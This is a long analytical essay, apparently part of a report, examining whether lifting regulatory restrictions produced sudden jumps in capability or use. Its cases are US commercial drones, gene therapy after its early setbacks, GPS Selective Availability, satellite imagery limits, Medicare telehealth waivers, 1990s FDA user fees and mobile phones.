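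The FAA had not expected consumer drones to spread so widely. Garvey and Salerno, in *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*, recall an earlier forecast of 25,000 small drones in American airspace by 2020. By the end of 2016, the hobby fleet alone was more than 40 times that size. Most of the unexpected growth therefore happened before the commercial rules changed or independently of that change.

### Did the numbers jump in 2016?

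Applications for pilot certificates did rise suddenly. McNabb (2016) reports in *Part 107* more than 12,000 in the first two weeks, over twice the number of exemptions the FAA ever granted. But the certificate was new, so there are no earlier applications to compare these with, and many early applicants had presumably been waiting for the rule or were already flying.

The rush soon faded, and the number of certified pilots then grew quickly and fairly steadily. About 6,000 people a week applied at the start, but the number of certified pilots grew by only about 850 to 1,000 a week in 2017. This is a range because the FAA gave two figures for the end of 2016, 29,000 in its text and 20,362 in a table. The number grew by about 44,000 a year from 2018 to 2020 and by about 57,000 a year over the next five years.

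Registrations of commercial drones are a less reliable guide. Online registration opened in April 2016, five months before Part 107 took effect, and owners registered about 1,000 drones a week for the rest of the year. The figures imply about 1,300 a week in 2017. Some of the early registrations were probably for drones people already owned, so the 2016 average may hide a modest increase after August, but it is very unlikely to hide a tenfold increase.

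Drone registrations rose most steeply later, in 2018. Owners registered 14,600 drones a month that year, about three times the earlier average, then 10,100 a month in 2019 and 7,850 in 2020, according to the FAA. One possible cause of the rise is an automated system for approving flights near airports, which the FAA introduced in May 2017. By the end of 2020, the system had approved almost 290,000 requests from commercial pilots. But the FAA does not explain the 2018 surge, and a change in how hobbyists registered their drones may also have contributed.

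The table compares the FAA's main forecasts with later counts. The FAA made its forecasts for 2017 and 2020 in 2017, and its forecast for 2025 in 2021. The actual figures for 2017 come from Airport Technology.

| End of year | Forecast of commercial drones | Registered commercial drones | Certified remote pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 42,000 | 20,362 or 29,000 |
| 2017 | 108,000 | 110,604 | 73,673 |
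| 2020 | 327,000 | 488,043 | 206,347 |
| 2025 | 835,000 | 424,516 active; 1,074,451 ever registered | 493,396 |

The FAA's count of the fleet fell between 2020 and 2025 mainly because the agency changed what it counted. A registration lasts three years, and the FAA had postponed the first renewals until December 2020. The total for that year therefore included many drones that owners had lost, broken or stopped using. The active count for 2025 leaves out expired and cancelled registrations, and it was only half the forecast. The count of every drone ever registered was 29% above the forecast.

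Neither count measures business activity directly. In the FAA's 2025 survey, 27% of operators registered under Part 107 flew only for recreation, and another 8% did not fly at all.

Some FAA forecasts allowed for a much bigger response to the relaxed rules. *Everything You Need to Know about the FAA's Latest 20-Year Market Outlook* (Van Wagenen, 2016) reported that in March 2016 the FAA expected annual sales of commercial drones to rise from 600,000 that year to 2.7 million in 2020. Owners had registered only 42,000 commercial drones by the end of 2016, although registrations and sales are different measures. A year later the FAA's most optimistic forecast was 1.1 million registered drones by 2020, more than twice the actual number, while its main forecast turned out too low.

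The evidence suggests that adoption of commercial drones grew rapidly, with a brief rush for certificates and several breaks in the statistics. It shows no sign of a jump in what the drones could do.

### Releasing the rest by waiver

Part 107 still restricted three valuable kinds of flight: at night, over people, and beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA relaxed the first two restrictions gradually. About nine in ten of the waivers it had approved by the end of 2020 were for night flights. A rule published that December, which took effect in 2021, allowed night flights and some flights over people without a waiver.

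This second relaxation didn't produce a visible surge either. The FAA's totals imply about 8,300 new registrations a month in 2021 and 2022, fewer than in 2019. Registrations rose to between 10,400 and 11,300 a month from 2023 to 2025. Many businesses that needed to fly at night already had waivers, so making those flights routine mostly saved them paperwork.

The FAA, however, rarely approved flights beyond the pilot's sight. These accounted for about 13% of waiver requests by the end of 2020, and the FAA put their approval rate at 2.8%. A drone that must stay in view can photograph a roof or inspect one bridge, but it can't follow a long pipeline unless observers stand along the route. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* gives the example of a disaster area stretching for dozens of miles. Many delivery customers also live too far away for the pilot to watch the whole trip.

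Flying far beyond the pilot's sight was a better candidate for stored capability, since military drones had done it for years. But commercial drones had to share the sky with light aircraft, which is a different problem from flying over a war zone. The FAA used its waivers and trial programmes partly to find out whether drones could share that airspace safely.

### Parcels in Rwanda and the United States

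Zipline, an American company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, less than two months after Part 107 took effect in the United States. Its small, self-flying aeroplanes carried the blood far beyond their operators' sight, dropped it by parachute and flew back to base. The research frontier for drone delivery was therefore well ahead of what most American customers could use.

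American companies got permission for drone delivery separately and each started in a few places, so the service did not begin nationwide on a single date. In December 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, suggested that drone delivery might be only four or five years away. Wing, a sister company of Google, received the first American air-carrier certificate for drone delivery in 2019. Zipline flew medical supplies in North Carolina under a waiver in 2020, and Amazon began delivering to customers in one town in California and one in Texas in late 2022.

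Rwanda's rules were more accommodating, but its first customers were also unusually well suited to drones. Hospitals urgently needed light, valuable supplies, and the roads to some hospitals were slow. The government could buy the service for many hospitals at once. An American household ordering toothpaste is usually on a good road, and a van can deliver the order along with dozens of others in one trip. Even with identical flight rules, drones would have had a harder time competing in an American suburb.

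In 2021, the FAA predicted "phenomenal" growth in professional drones if parcel delivery could meet safety rules and make business sense, but it described demand for such services as still partly latent and experimental. Even with permission to fly, a company would not know how many people would pay for drone delivery or how many would object to the noise.

The comparison shows that American restrictions held back a working technology. But we can't infer from it how many drone deliveries Americans would have bought without the restrictions, and Rwanda's early success in delivering blood by drone is weak evidence that delivery of ordinary parcels would have become common at the same time.

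### Waiting for Part 108

The FAA has proposed a general rule, called Part 108, for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The proposal, published on 7 August 2025, covers parcel delivery, farming, surveying and other uses, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It would replace many individual waivers with a standard way to get permission.

By early December 2026, the Part 108 rule still had no direct effect on flights because the FAA had not issued the final version. DroneXL (2026) reports that the agency missed President Trump's 1 February deadline. Congress had set the next deadline for 7 December. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July.

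The hardest dispute is over which aircraft should give way. The proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. Pilots without the broadcasting equipment have an obvious reason to object. A drone can receive a broadcast much more easily than it can spot a small plane that sends no signal, so the proposal would partly solve a technical problem by changing the duties of human pilots.

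The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. GAO later found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. These gaps are some evidence that the delay is due to more than paperwork, although they don't show that every long flight is unsafe. A drone following a remote power line creates much less risk than hundreds of delivery drones over a city.

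Trials will continue alongside the new rule. Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* that an earlier FAA programme ended in 2025 after it revealed more difficulties, and that its successor will test drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The FAA calls its approach "phased" and "incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Selected users gain experience before everyone else gets permission, as with staged access to some AI models.

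Drones over 55 pounds still need special exemptions for commercial use. Applications for these exemptions have declined even as registrations of the drones have grown, and the FAA suspects that many operators are waiting for permanent rules. If so, approvals could bunch together when those rules take effect, as applications for pilot certificates did in 2016.

The FAA expects the number of large drones to grow from about 8,300 at the end of 2025 to 55,500 at the end of 2030, or 46% a year. It leaves proposed rules out of its forecasts, so this growth does not depend on Part 108. Growth under Part 108 would show that the old restrictions had stored up capability only if the fleet, or the work it did, grew faster than 46% a year and a backlog of applications did not explain the extra growth.

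Companies will also need enough drones. American imports of small drones fell from 155,000 in 2024 to 42,000 in 2025, while the government was trying to reduce dependence on China. Many American manufacturers still use Chinese batteries, motors and flight controllers. An operator that gets permission for long flights may therefore have to wait for an affordable drone, or pay more for one than the work is worth.

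## Did gene therapy return abruptly after its early setbacks?

Gene therapy recovered slowly. Regulators halted dozens of trials after a death in 1999 and two cases of leukaemia in 2002, and American regulators began to relax their main halt within three months. But Europe did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, and more approvals followed gradually over about a decade. Researchers spent much of the intervening time looking for safer ways to get genes into the body, so most of the treatments that eventually became available to doctors did not exist when the trials stopped.

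Gene therapy treats disease by adding genetic material to a patient's cells or changing what is already there. To deliver a gene, researchers usually replace the harmful genes in a virus with the useful one. They call the altered virus a vector. Doctors can inject the vector into the body, or take cells out, treat them with the vector and put them back.

### A death and two cases of leukaemia

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with diet and pills. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was not meant to improve his health. In September 1999, doctors injected him with an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died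 four days later.

Seventeen people had received the treatment before Gelsinger and developed flu-like symptoms. Investigators found that the researchers had not told him about earlier patients' side effects or about two monkeys that had died after high doses. His liver tests were poor enough that he arguably should not have received the injection. James Wilson, who directed the institute running the trial, also had a stake in the company that owned the technology.

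The leukaemia cases came from a trial in Paris for babies born without a working immune system, a condition called X-linked SCID. Alain Fischer's team took cells from the babies' bone marrow and added the missing gene with a retrovirus, which inserts genetic material into a cell's DNA. Nine of the 11 children developed working immune systems. But two of them got leukaemia almost three years after treatment, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003). In both children the retrovirus had inserted itself in or near a gene called LMO-2 and switched that gene on, which helped the cells multiply. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* reports that five of 20 children in Europe eventually got leukaemia and one of them died.

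### What regulators halted, and for how long

In January 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended human research at Wilson's institute but did not stop gene therapy trials across the country. Wilson later accepted a five-year restriction on human research.

The leukaemia cases led to wider halts. After the first, in September 2002, the FDA stopped three American trials that closely resembled the French one. Germany's regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), stopped all treatment with cells modified using retroviruses. The FDA's advisers recommended in October that the American trials resume with extra safeguards, but the second case came to light before they did. On 14 January 2003 the FDA halted another 27 trials, covering every trial that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells. The 30 halted trials made up about 15% of the gene therapy trials then under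 way in the United States.

In its original notice, reprinted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003), the FDA offered to consider exceptions for patients with life-threatening diseases and no good alternative. The agency eased the halt in April 2003, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. Germany had already decided in February to let several of its trials continue, some with changes.

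Some researchers were more cautious than the FDA required. Carl June stopped an HIV trial after a warning letter from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), even though the trial used mature immune cells, which had shown no sign of causing leukaemia in hundreds of patient-years. Harry Malech told the NIH committee that he would wait a year or two before starting his SCID trial, whatever it recommended. Some of the work therefore stopped for longer than the official halt.

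Unlike the bans on selling crops or flying drones for money, these halts also restricted research. Stopping a clinical trial keeps a treatment from patients and keeps researchers from learning whether it works. Only laboratory and animal research could continue as before.

### What slowed down

The number of gene therapy trials in the United States fell sharply, from 91 in 1999 to 34 in 2001 (Zimmer 2013). Zimmer describes the 34 as ongoing trials, but about 200 were under way in early 2003, so both figures are probably counts of trials that began in the given year.

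Worldwide, the recovery took most of a decade. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) reports 117 new trials in 1999, a peak of 120 in 2008, another dip, and then 163 in 2015. Between 1989 and 1999 the annual number had grown by about 12 a year. If that growth had continued, about 300 trials would have started in 2015, nearly twice the actual number. However, the earlier growth may have owed a lot to excessive optimism in the 1990s.

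Patents are a better guide to what happened in laboratories. Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, found that organisations filed about 11% fewer gene therapy patent applications in the three years after the setbacks of 2000–2002 than before them. Their model implies that biotechnology companies cut their filings by about 29% and older drug companies by about 23%, while universities and other public research bodies filed about 15% more. Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their gene therapy units.

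The technology crash of 2000 also reduced investment in biotechnology, but it was probably not the main cause. Kapoor and Klueter found no similar fall in patents for monoclonal antibodies, another new type of treatment that relied on many of the same investors.

If progress had fallen only as much as patents did, research would have continued at about 90% of its earlier pace, and three years of disruption would have set the field back about four months. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because patents do not reflect the lost trials. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* also describes a sharp decline in grants for basic research and for making vectors. Public laboratories kept working, but some had less money to turn their results into treatments.

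### The search for safer viruses

A promising replacement for the adenovirus, the adeno-associated virus (AAV), already existed. AAV does not cause disease in people, and the immune system barely reacts to it. By 1994, Jude Samulski and a student had shown that a gene delivered by AAV could stay active for an animal's whole life. Before Gelsinger's death, Katherine High's team had used AAV to treat haemophilia in mice and then in dogs.

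Wilson had studied AAV too, but had set it aside because adenoviruses delivered genes more efficiently. After the death, he chose to make safe vectors more efficient rather than try to make efficient vectors safer. The restriction on him covered only trials in people, so he could continue his laboratory work, with a grant from the drug company SmithKline Beecham.

Zimmer reports that by 2005 Wilson's team had found about 300 new AAVs. One of them, AAV8, was 100 times as efficient in the liver as the AAV researchers had used before. Another, AAV9, could reach the brain through the bloodstream. The team supplied the viruses to other laboratories, which used them in their own trials.

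Progress with retroviruses depended more on patients. In 2009, an Italian team led by Maria Grazia Roncarolo reported that its retroviral therapy for a different form of SCID had worked without causing leukaemia.

So research continued while use was restricted, but much of it aimed to remove the dangers that had led to the restrictions. The accidents may have sped up the work on AAV, since Wilson might otherwise have stayed with adenoviruses longer. Lifting every restriction in 2000 would have allowed the more dangerous vectors into use, because the better ones were not ready.

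### How quickly approvals came

China approved the first gene therapy, Gendicine, in 2003. It treats head and neck cancer with an adenovirus, the same type of virus that Gelsinger had received. In 2012 Europe approved Glybera, an AAV treatment for a rare disorder that stops the body breaking down fats. In 2015 the FDA approved Imlygic, a modified herpes virus that attacks melanoma.

The FDA approved its first three gene therapies of other kinds in 2017. Two were CAR-T therapies, in which doctors alter a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. The third, Luxturna, uses AAV to treat an inherited form of blindness. In late 2023 Britain and then the United States approved Casgevy, the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

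The table counts new gene therapies approved in the United States, including genetically modified cells. It leaves out later approvals of the same product for other conditions.

| Year | Approvals | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | Imlygic |
| 2016 | 0 | – |
| 2017 | 3 | Kymriah, Yescarta, Luxturna |
| 2018 | 0 | – |
| 2019 | 1 | Zolgensma |
| 2020 | 1 | Tecartus |
| 2021 | 2 | Abecma, Breyanzi |
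| 2022 | 5 | Carvykti, Zynteglo, Skysona, Hemgenix, Adstiladrin |
| 2023 | 5 | Vyjuvek, Elevidys, Roctavian, Casgevy, Lyfgenia |
| 2024 | 5 | Lenmeldy, Beqvez, Tecelra, Aucatzyl, Kebilidi |

Regulators worldwide had approved 46 gene therapies by mid-2026, five of them in the previous three months, according to Citeline's *Q2 2026 Gene, Cell + RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026).

Gene therapy recovered gradually. If the halts of 2002 and 2003 had been holding back finished treatments, we would expect a cluster of approvals a few years after they ended, but the FDA approved no gene therapies for 12 years. Several later products also depend on newer inventions. Casgevy, for example, uses CRISPR, which scientists did not turn into a gene-editing tool until 2012, so regulators could not have been holding it back in 2003.

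Investment returned much more suddenly than treatments did. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* dates investors' renewed interest to about 2012. Investors put almost $6 billion into the field in the 18 months to July 2015, according to BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (2015). By one earlier count, gene therapy companies had raised about $4.3 billion in their whole history. Most of the experts BioCentury polled said better vectors had laid the groundwork, although some thought excitement about CAR-T and gene editing was the real catalyst.

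Approval did not guarantee use either. Glybera's maker wanted about €1.1 million per patient, and France's health authority declined to recommend the treatment. The maker let the licence lapse in 2017 because of high costs, according to *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders*. *Clinical hematopoietic stem cell-based gene therapy* reports that Zynteglo and Skysona also left the European market because their maker and the health systems could not agree on payment.

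### Would earlier permission have helped?

When a treatment arrives long after a restriction, regulators may have kept a working treatment from patients, or the treatment may not have worked yet. To tell which, it helps to check whether a working version existed when the restriction began and what happened where regulators were more permissive.

In most of gene therapy, technical problems seem to have caused the delay. Science News reports that researchers treated almost 4,000 patients in 500 trials during the 1990s, with virtually no success. Regulators had allowed all those trials. An NIH panel warned in 1995 that the available vectors were inefficient and that researchers were overselling their results. China fully approved Gendicine, an adenovirus treatment, in 2003, but it did not become a standard cancer treatment in other countries.

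Monoclonal antibodies recovered much faster from a similar crisis. Fifteen of the 16 leading candidates had failed by the early 1990s, and in 1992 the FDA rejected a prominent one. Two years later it approved another, ReoPro. Mouse proteins had caused many of the problems, and Kapoor and Klueter explain that companies had already been replacing them with human ones. The field recovered quickly because an improved product was nearly ready. Gene therapy had AAV in 1999, but not yet the versions that worked well in the liver or the brain.

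Some of the missing knowledge also took time to emerge. The French children seemed cured for almost three years before the first leukaemias appeared, and *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* describes a sixth case some fifteen years after the others. Treating more children in 2001 would have exposed more of them to the risk of leukaemia before anyone knew about it.

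### What caution cost

The argument that regulation delayed treatment is stronger for SCID than for gene therapy as a whole. A therapy for it already worked in most patients, and the disease usually kills untreated children within a year. Roncarolo's trial in Milan could enrol only one patient at a time and took eight years to treat 14 children. Europe did not approve the resulting therapy, Strimvelis, until 2016. The team might have finished some years earlier if it had been free to treat several children at once, although finding patients would still have taken time because so few babies have the disease.

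Caution also spread to work that nobody had halted. In the mid-2000s, Samulski told people that he worked on "biological nanoparticles" because the words "gene therapy" put them off. Jennifer Doudna, who later helped invent CRISPR gene editing, recalled in Distillations that researchers did not want the term in their grant applications. Samulski credits foundations set up by parents of sick children with keeping some laboratories open. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Gelsinger's death set the field back by years.

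With more money, researchers might have found the better AAVs sooner and tested them in more diseases. High's haemophilia therapy had worked in dogs before 1999, yet it was still in its final stage of trials in late 2021. It is hard to say how much of that time was avoidable, but the trial counts, the patents and the failures of the 1990s suggest that lost funding and caution lengthened a mainly technical delay. Progress does not jump when such a delay ends, because the research that nobody funded still has to be done.

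### Deaths and one-off treatments since 2025

Gene therapy has since had another safety crisis, this time with a product already on sale. The FDA approved Elevidys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, in 2023. In 2025 two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. Elevidys uses a high dose of AAV, and Wilson had warned in 2018 that high doses had damaged animals' livers and nerves.

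In July 2025 the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused and then agreed, and within a week the FDA let it resume supplying patients who could still walk. The product was the same as before, since a week is too short to develop a better one. The FDA later restricted the licence to those patients.

It is also unclear how much benefit the early approval brought. The FDA first approved Elevidys because it raised the level of a muscle protein. Drug Discovery News cites recent failures in late-stage trials of Duchenne gene therapies as evidence that raising the protein level does not reliably improve movement.

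In the same year, doctors gave the first gene-editing treatment made for a single patient. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a rare disorder that, like Gelsinger's, lets ammonia build up in the blood. Doctors designed a CRISPR treatment for his particular mutation and delivered it in tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus. He had received his first dose by the age of seven months, and his body then handled ammonia better. The editing method dated from 2016 and 2017, so even this quick success came from recent research.

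For treatments like KJ's, regulation may be a larger obstacle than the science. The FDA normally expects a trial with many patients, which is impossible if only one person has the mutation. In November 2025 its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for such treatments. If several patients were treated successfully, each with a different tailor-made version, those results could support approval of the shared method. Developers would still have to design, make and test a version for each new mutation, so patients would get these treatments a few at a time.

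The FDA has not relaxed its standards for gene therapy in general. Insights.bio's *Industry Insights* (2026) reports that the agency told the company uniQure that early trial results, compared with outside records of untreated patients, were not enough to support an application for a Huntington's disease therapy. The agency strongly recommended a randomised trial in which some patients would have sham surgery.

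## Which lifted restrictions did produce a sudden jump?

The technologies described so far mostly came back slowly after a restriction ended, but a few restrictions have ended in a sudden jump. The clearest case is satellite navigation. Just after midnight on 2 May 2000, US Eastern time, civilian GPS became several times more accurate worldwide within a minute or two. Sharper satellite photographs, remote medical appointments and many new drugs also reached Americans quickly after the government changed its rules. These cases show what makes a jump possible, but they can't show how common jumps are, because they stand out for having jumped.

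### GPS accuracy in May 2000

A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals. For national-security reasons, the US government deliberately added errors to the signals civilians used, while its armed forces had a more precise service. On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that this practice, called Selective Availability, would stop at midnight.

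A monitoring station in Erlanger, Kentucky, logged its apparent position every 30 seconds before and after the change. The radius containing 95% of the readings shrank from 45 metres on 1 May to 6.3 metres on 3 May. These figures come from US National Geodetic Survey data in *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, which also shows the added error disappearing at the same moment at stations from Alaska to Kenya and Antarctica.

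Erlanger's receiver was better than most because it could correct for distortion in the upper atmosphere. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that accuracy for civilians in general would improve from within 100 metres to within 20, which is still a fivefold gain. Existing receivers got this gain without modification, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). The government's decision explains the whole jump, since no better satellites were launched that night.

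But the satellites could already send accurate signals, and the armed forces were using them, so the restriction had not stored up years of research. In the rough formula for J, nearly all of the jump came from a gap that the government had created on purpose. Ending the degradation a few years earlier would probably have produced much the same jump.

Some civilians had also been correcting the errors with differential GPS, in which a ground station at a known location measures the error in the signals and broadcasts a correction. The US Coast Guard's version was accurate to between one and three metres, better than the basic signal even after May 2000, so ships kept using it for safety-critical navigation. A haulage company that only wanted to know roughly where its lorries were could now use the basic signal alone.

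Accuracy jumped, but the number of users may not have. Officials expected the better signal to speed up adoption, which still depended on people buying receivers and companies designing products around them. The change seems to have disrupted little, since it mostly made existing products work better. It has also lasted, and *Selective Availability* records that in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the public signal. The armed forces instead worked on ways to keep GPS from enemies by blocking it in a single region.

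### Sharper satellite images in 2014

Until June 2014, the US government did not let the satellite company DigitalGlobe sell images with a resolution finer than 50 centimetres to anyone but the government itself. At that resolution, each pixel covers a square of ground half a metre wide. The company already had two satellites that could take sharper images, but it had to degrade those images before selling them to other customers, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*.

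DigitalGlobe asked in May 2013 for permission to sell sharper images, as Clark (2014) reports in *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers*, and announced on 11 June 2014 that it had won approval. It could immediately sell images at a resolution of about 40 centimetres, Reuters (2014) reported. The limit would fall to 25 centimetres six months after a new satellite, WorldView-3, became operational, according to Via Satellite's *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014). WorldView-3 was due to launch that August and could capture images at 31 centimetres.

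The rule change immediately released a modest amount of stored-up capability. Going from 50 to 40 centimetres gives 56% more pixels for the same piece of ground. Going from 50 to 31 centimetres gives 2.6 times as many pixels, but that required the new satellite as well as the new rule, so customers had to wait until the satellite was ready.

Access jumped on the day of the decision, while the satellites' ability stayed the same. The effect on use is less certain. Reuters reported that the change could open up $400 million of additional business, but that was a forecast. Some customers, such as city planners, could already get sharper pictures by hiring a plane, because the government placed far fewer limits on photography from aircraft. This is one reason to doubt that the new images caused much upheaval. SpaceNews reports that DigitalGlobe cited competition from aerial photography when it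 asked for the change.

Within two months of the decision, DigitalGlobe (2014) moved the planned launch of another 30-centimetre satellite up to mid-2016 and called the new rule a significant catalyst. If permission to sell sharper images made the company build faster, the old limit had probably slowed it down, and so had stored up less capability than its duration would suggest.

### Remote medical appointments in 2020

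Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, paid for few remote appointments before 2020. Patients generally had to live in an area that was rural or short of health workers, and most had to travel to a clinic or hospital to speak to a doctor elsewhere. On 6 March 2020 the government began waiving these limits because of COVID-19. Patients could now take appointments at home, some of them by ordinary telephone, and doctors could use consumer services such as Skype and FaceTime.

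Remote appointments then rose faster than almost anything else in this history. The table gives average weekly Medicare primary care visits for the weeks ending in each month. The figures are based on insurance claims and come from *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), a report by ASPE, a research office in the US health department.

| Month in 2020 | Remote visits per week | In-person visits per week |
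|---|---|---|
| January | 2,800 | 5.2 million |
| February | 2,300 | 4.9 million |
| March | 110,000 | 3.9 million |
| April | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| May | 1.0 million | 2.5 million |

Remote visits peaked at 1.28 million in the week ending 22 April, less than seven weeks after the first waivers. By early June the number had fallen to about 700,000.

The waivers don't fully explain the rise in remote visits, because the pandemic also gave patients a strong reason to stay at home. In-person visits fell by two-thirds between February and April, and remote visits replaced only about a third of those lost. Local outbreaks seem to have mattered less than the national emergency. In April, doctors conducted 64% of Medicare primary care visits remotely in Minneapolis and 60% in Detroit, although the rate of COVID-19 hospitalisation among Medicare patients was 12 times as high in Detroit. ASPE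 suggests that doctors' readiness to use the technology may explain some of the differences between cities.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, helps to separate the two causes. It doesn't depend on Medicare's payments in the way private doctors do. According to *20 Years of Telehealth in the Veterans Health Administration* (Heyworth, Shah and Galpin, 2024), it had its own system for video appointments at home by 2017, and a 2018 law allowed its staff to treat patients across state lines. So the main legal barriers were gone before the pandemic began.

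Dardashti, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) counted home video visits in *Sociodemographic patterns of provider-to-home telehealth use within the Veterans Health Administration*. The quarterly rate rose from 1.3 visits per 1,000 patients in late 2015 to 34 in early 2020, then averaged 348 over the next three years. Use grew 26-fold in the little over four years before the pandemic, then about tenfold after it began. At the earlier pace, that tenfold rise would have taken about three years.

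Medicare's jump therefore probably required both the waivers and the pandemic. Most patients could not have used Medicare to pay for a remote appointment at home without the waivers. If the waivers had come without a pandemic, remote visits would probably have grown rapidly over several years, as they did among veterans, rather than reaching a million a week by April.

The brief return of Medicare's rules showed that they also had an effect of their own. The waivers lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, found that over the next 17 days the remote share of visits fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% among those in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative. They think many clinicians feared that they would not get paid.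 The waivers lapsed again in January 2026, and Congress then extended them to the end of 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*.

Much of the jump reversed as the pandemic eased. Among Medicare patients who used a service that doctors could provide remotely, 48% had at least one remote appointment in 2020 and 23% in 2025, according to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026). Remote visits fell much more steeply as a share of all outpatient visits, from over 40% in the first months of the pandemic to about 5%. That is still far higher than in February 2020, when fewer than one in 1,000 primary care visits were remote.

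Even this jump disrupted medicine less than the number of calls might suggest, because remote appointments seem mainly to have replaced trips to the doctor. Michigan Medicine's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn't driven up total visits* describes a study of nearly 539 million appointments that did not find the large increase in visits some had feared easy access would cause. In mental health and the non-surgical specialties, total visits declined slightly up to June 2024.

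### The wave of drug approvals in 1996

In the early 1990s many finished drugs were waiting for approval because the FDA had too few people to review them. The agency has since acknowledged that it could not give every reviewer a computer, and that patients in other countries got new AIDS drugs sooner. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required drug companies to pay for faster reviews. Dickinson's *FDA User Fees To Speed Drug Review* reported that the law was to raise $330 million and fund 600 more reviewers.

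Four years later, in 1996, the FDA approved 53 drugs containing an active substance new to the American market, up from 28 in 1995 (FDA 1997). Total approvals, including new versions and combinations of older substances, rose from 82 to 131.

Clearing a queue can produce a wave like this even if the rate of invention doesn't change. Suppose companies submit 30 drugs a year and each waits 30 months for a decision. If the agency gradually cuts the wait to 18 months, it approves an extra 30 drugs while the queue shrinks. After that it goes back to approving 30 a year, although patients continue to get each new drug a year earlier. The FDA's actual approvals also fell back, from 39 drugs with new active substances in 1997 to 30 in 1998.

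But faster reviews alone can't explain most of the rise in 1996. The median time to approval fell by only about a month that year, from 16.5 months to 15.4. Reaching every decision a month earlier would have raised the year's approvals by about 9%, but they rose by 60%. Companies may have submitted more applications in the years before, or the FDA may have finished an unusual number of old cases. The agency credited the fees in the year when the five-year programme came up for renewal, so its explanation is less reliable than its counts.

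This jump was in access to finished drugs, and it was slower than the jump in GPS accuracy because the FDA first had to hire and train people. The fee system that helped cause the wave outlasted it. Congress renewed the fees in 1997 and 2002, and by about 2000 they were nearly half of what the FDA spent on reviewing drugs, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*. The extra drugs probably caused little disruption, since each treated a particular condition and reached patients through doctors who could choose whether to prescribe it.

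### Why mobile phones did not jump

American mobile phones look like a clear case of stored capability. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, argues that cellular technology was ready for use in the early 1970s, but Americans could not buy the service until late 1983. The Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, could not decide whether AT&T, the dominant telephone company, should have a monopoly, share the market or stay out of it. Hausman estimates that this indecision delayed the service by seven to ten years. Meanwhile, companies in Scandinavia and Japan were selling mobile service with equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented.

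The service spread gradually once it finally began. It opened in Chicago in late 1983, in Los Angeles during the 1984 Olympics, and in the other large cities over the next year. The commission had planned to compare rival applications for some licences at hearings, but these threatened to become legally complicated, so it later awarded many of the licences by lottery. Companies had to build a network in each city, and customers had to buy a phone.

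Growth was fast and continued for years. By the end of 1996 Americans had about 42 million mobile phones, whereas AT&T had once predicted about one million by 1999. Hausman's growth rate of 25% to 35% a year is too low for the whole period. Even at 35%, the country would have needed more than a million subscribers by the end of 1984, when the service was about a year old. Growth must have been faster in the early years, from a very small base. In the late 1980s and early 1990s demand exceeded the available radio frequencies in New York and Los Angeles, another limit that the first licences had not removed.

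Although no jump followed, Hausman estimates that the delay cost consumers close to $100 billion in total, measured as the value they would have got from the service beyond what they would have paid for it. For 1983 alone, the estimates run from $17 billion to $34 billion in 1994 prices, even assuming that phones would have cost 50% more than in 1994.

These figures may be too high. The larger one assumes that Americans in 1983 would have taken up the service as widely as they did in 1994, and the smaller one assumes half that demand. Computer chips were much more primitive in the 1970s, so an earlier start might have meant a decade of expensive car phones for a few customers. Hausman had also testified for local telephone companies in a different dispute with the commission. Even a much smaller loss would show that a restriction can be very costly without storing up capability that later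 arrives all at once.

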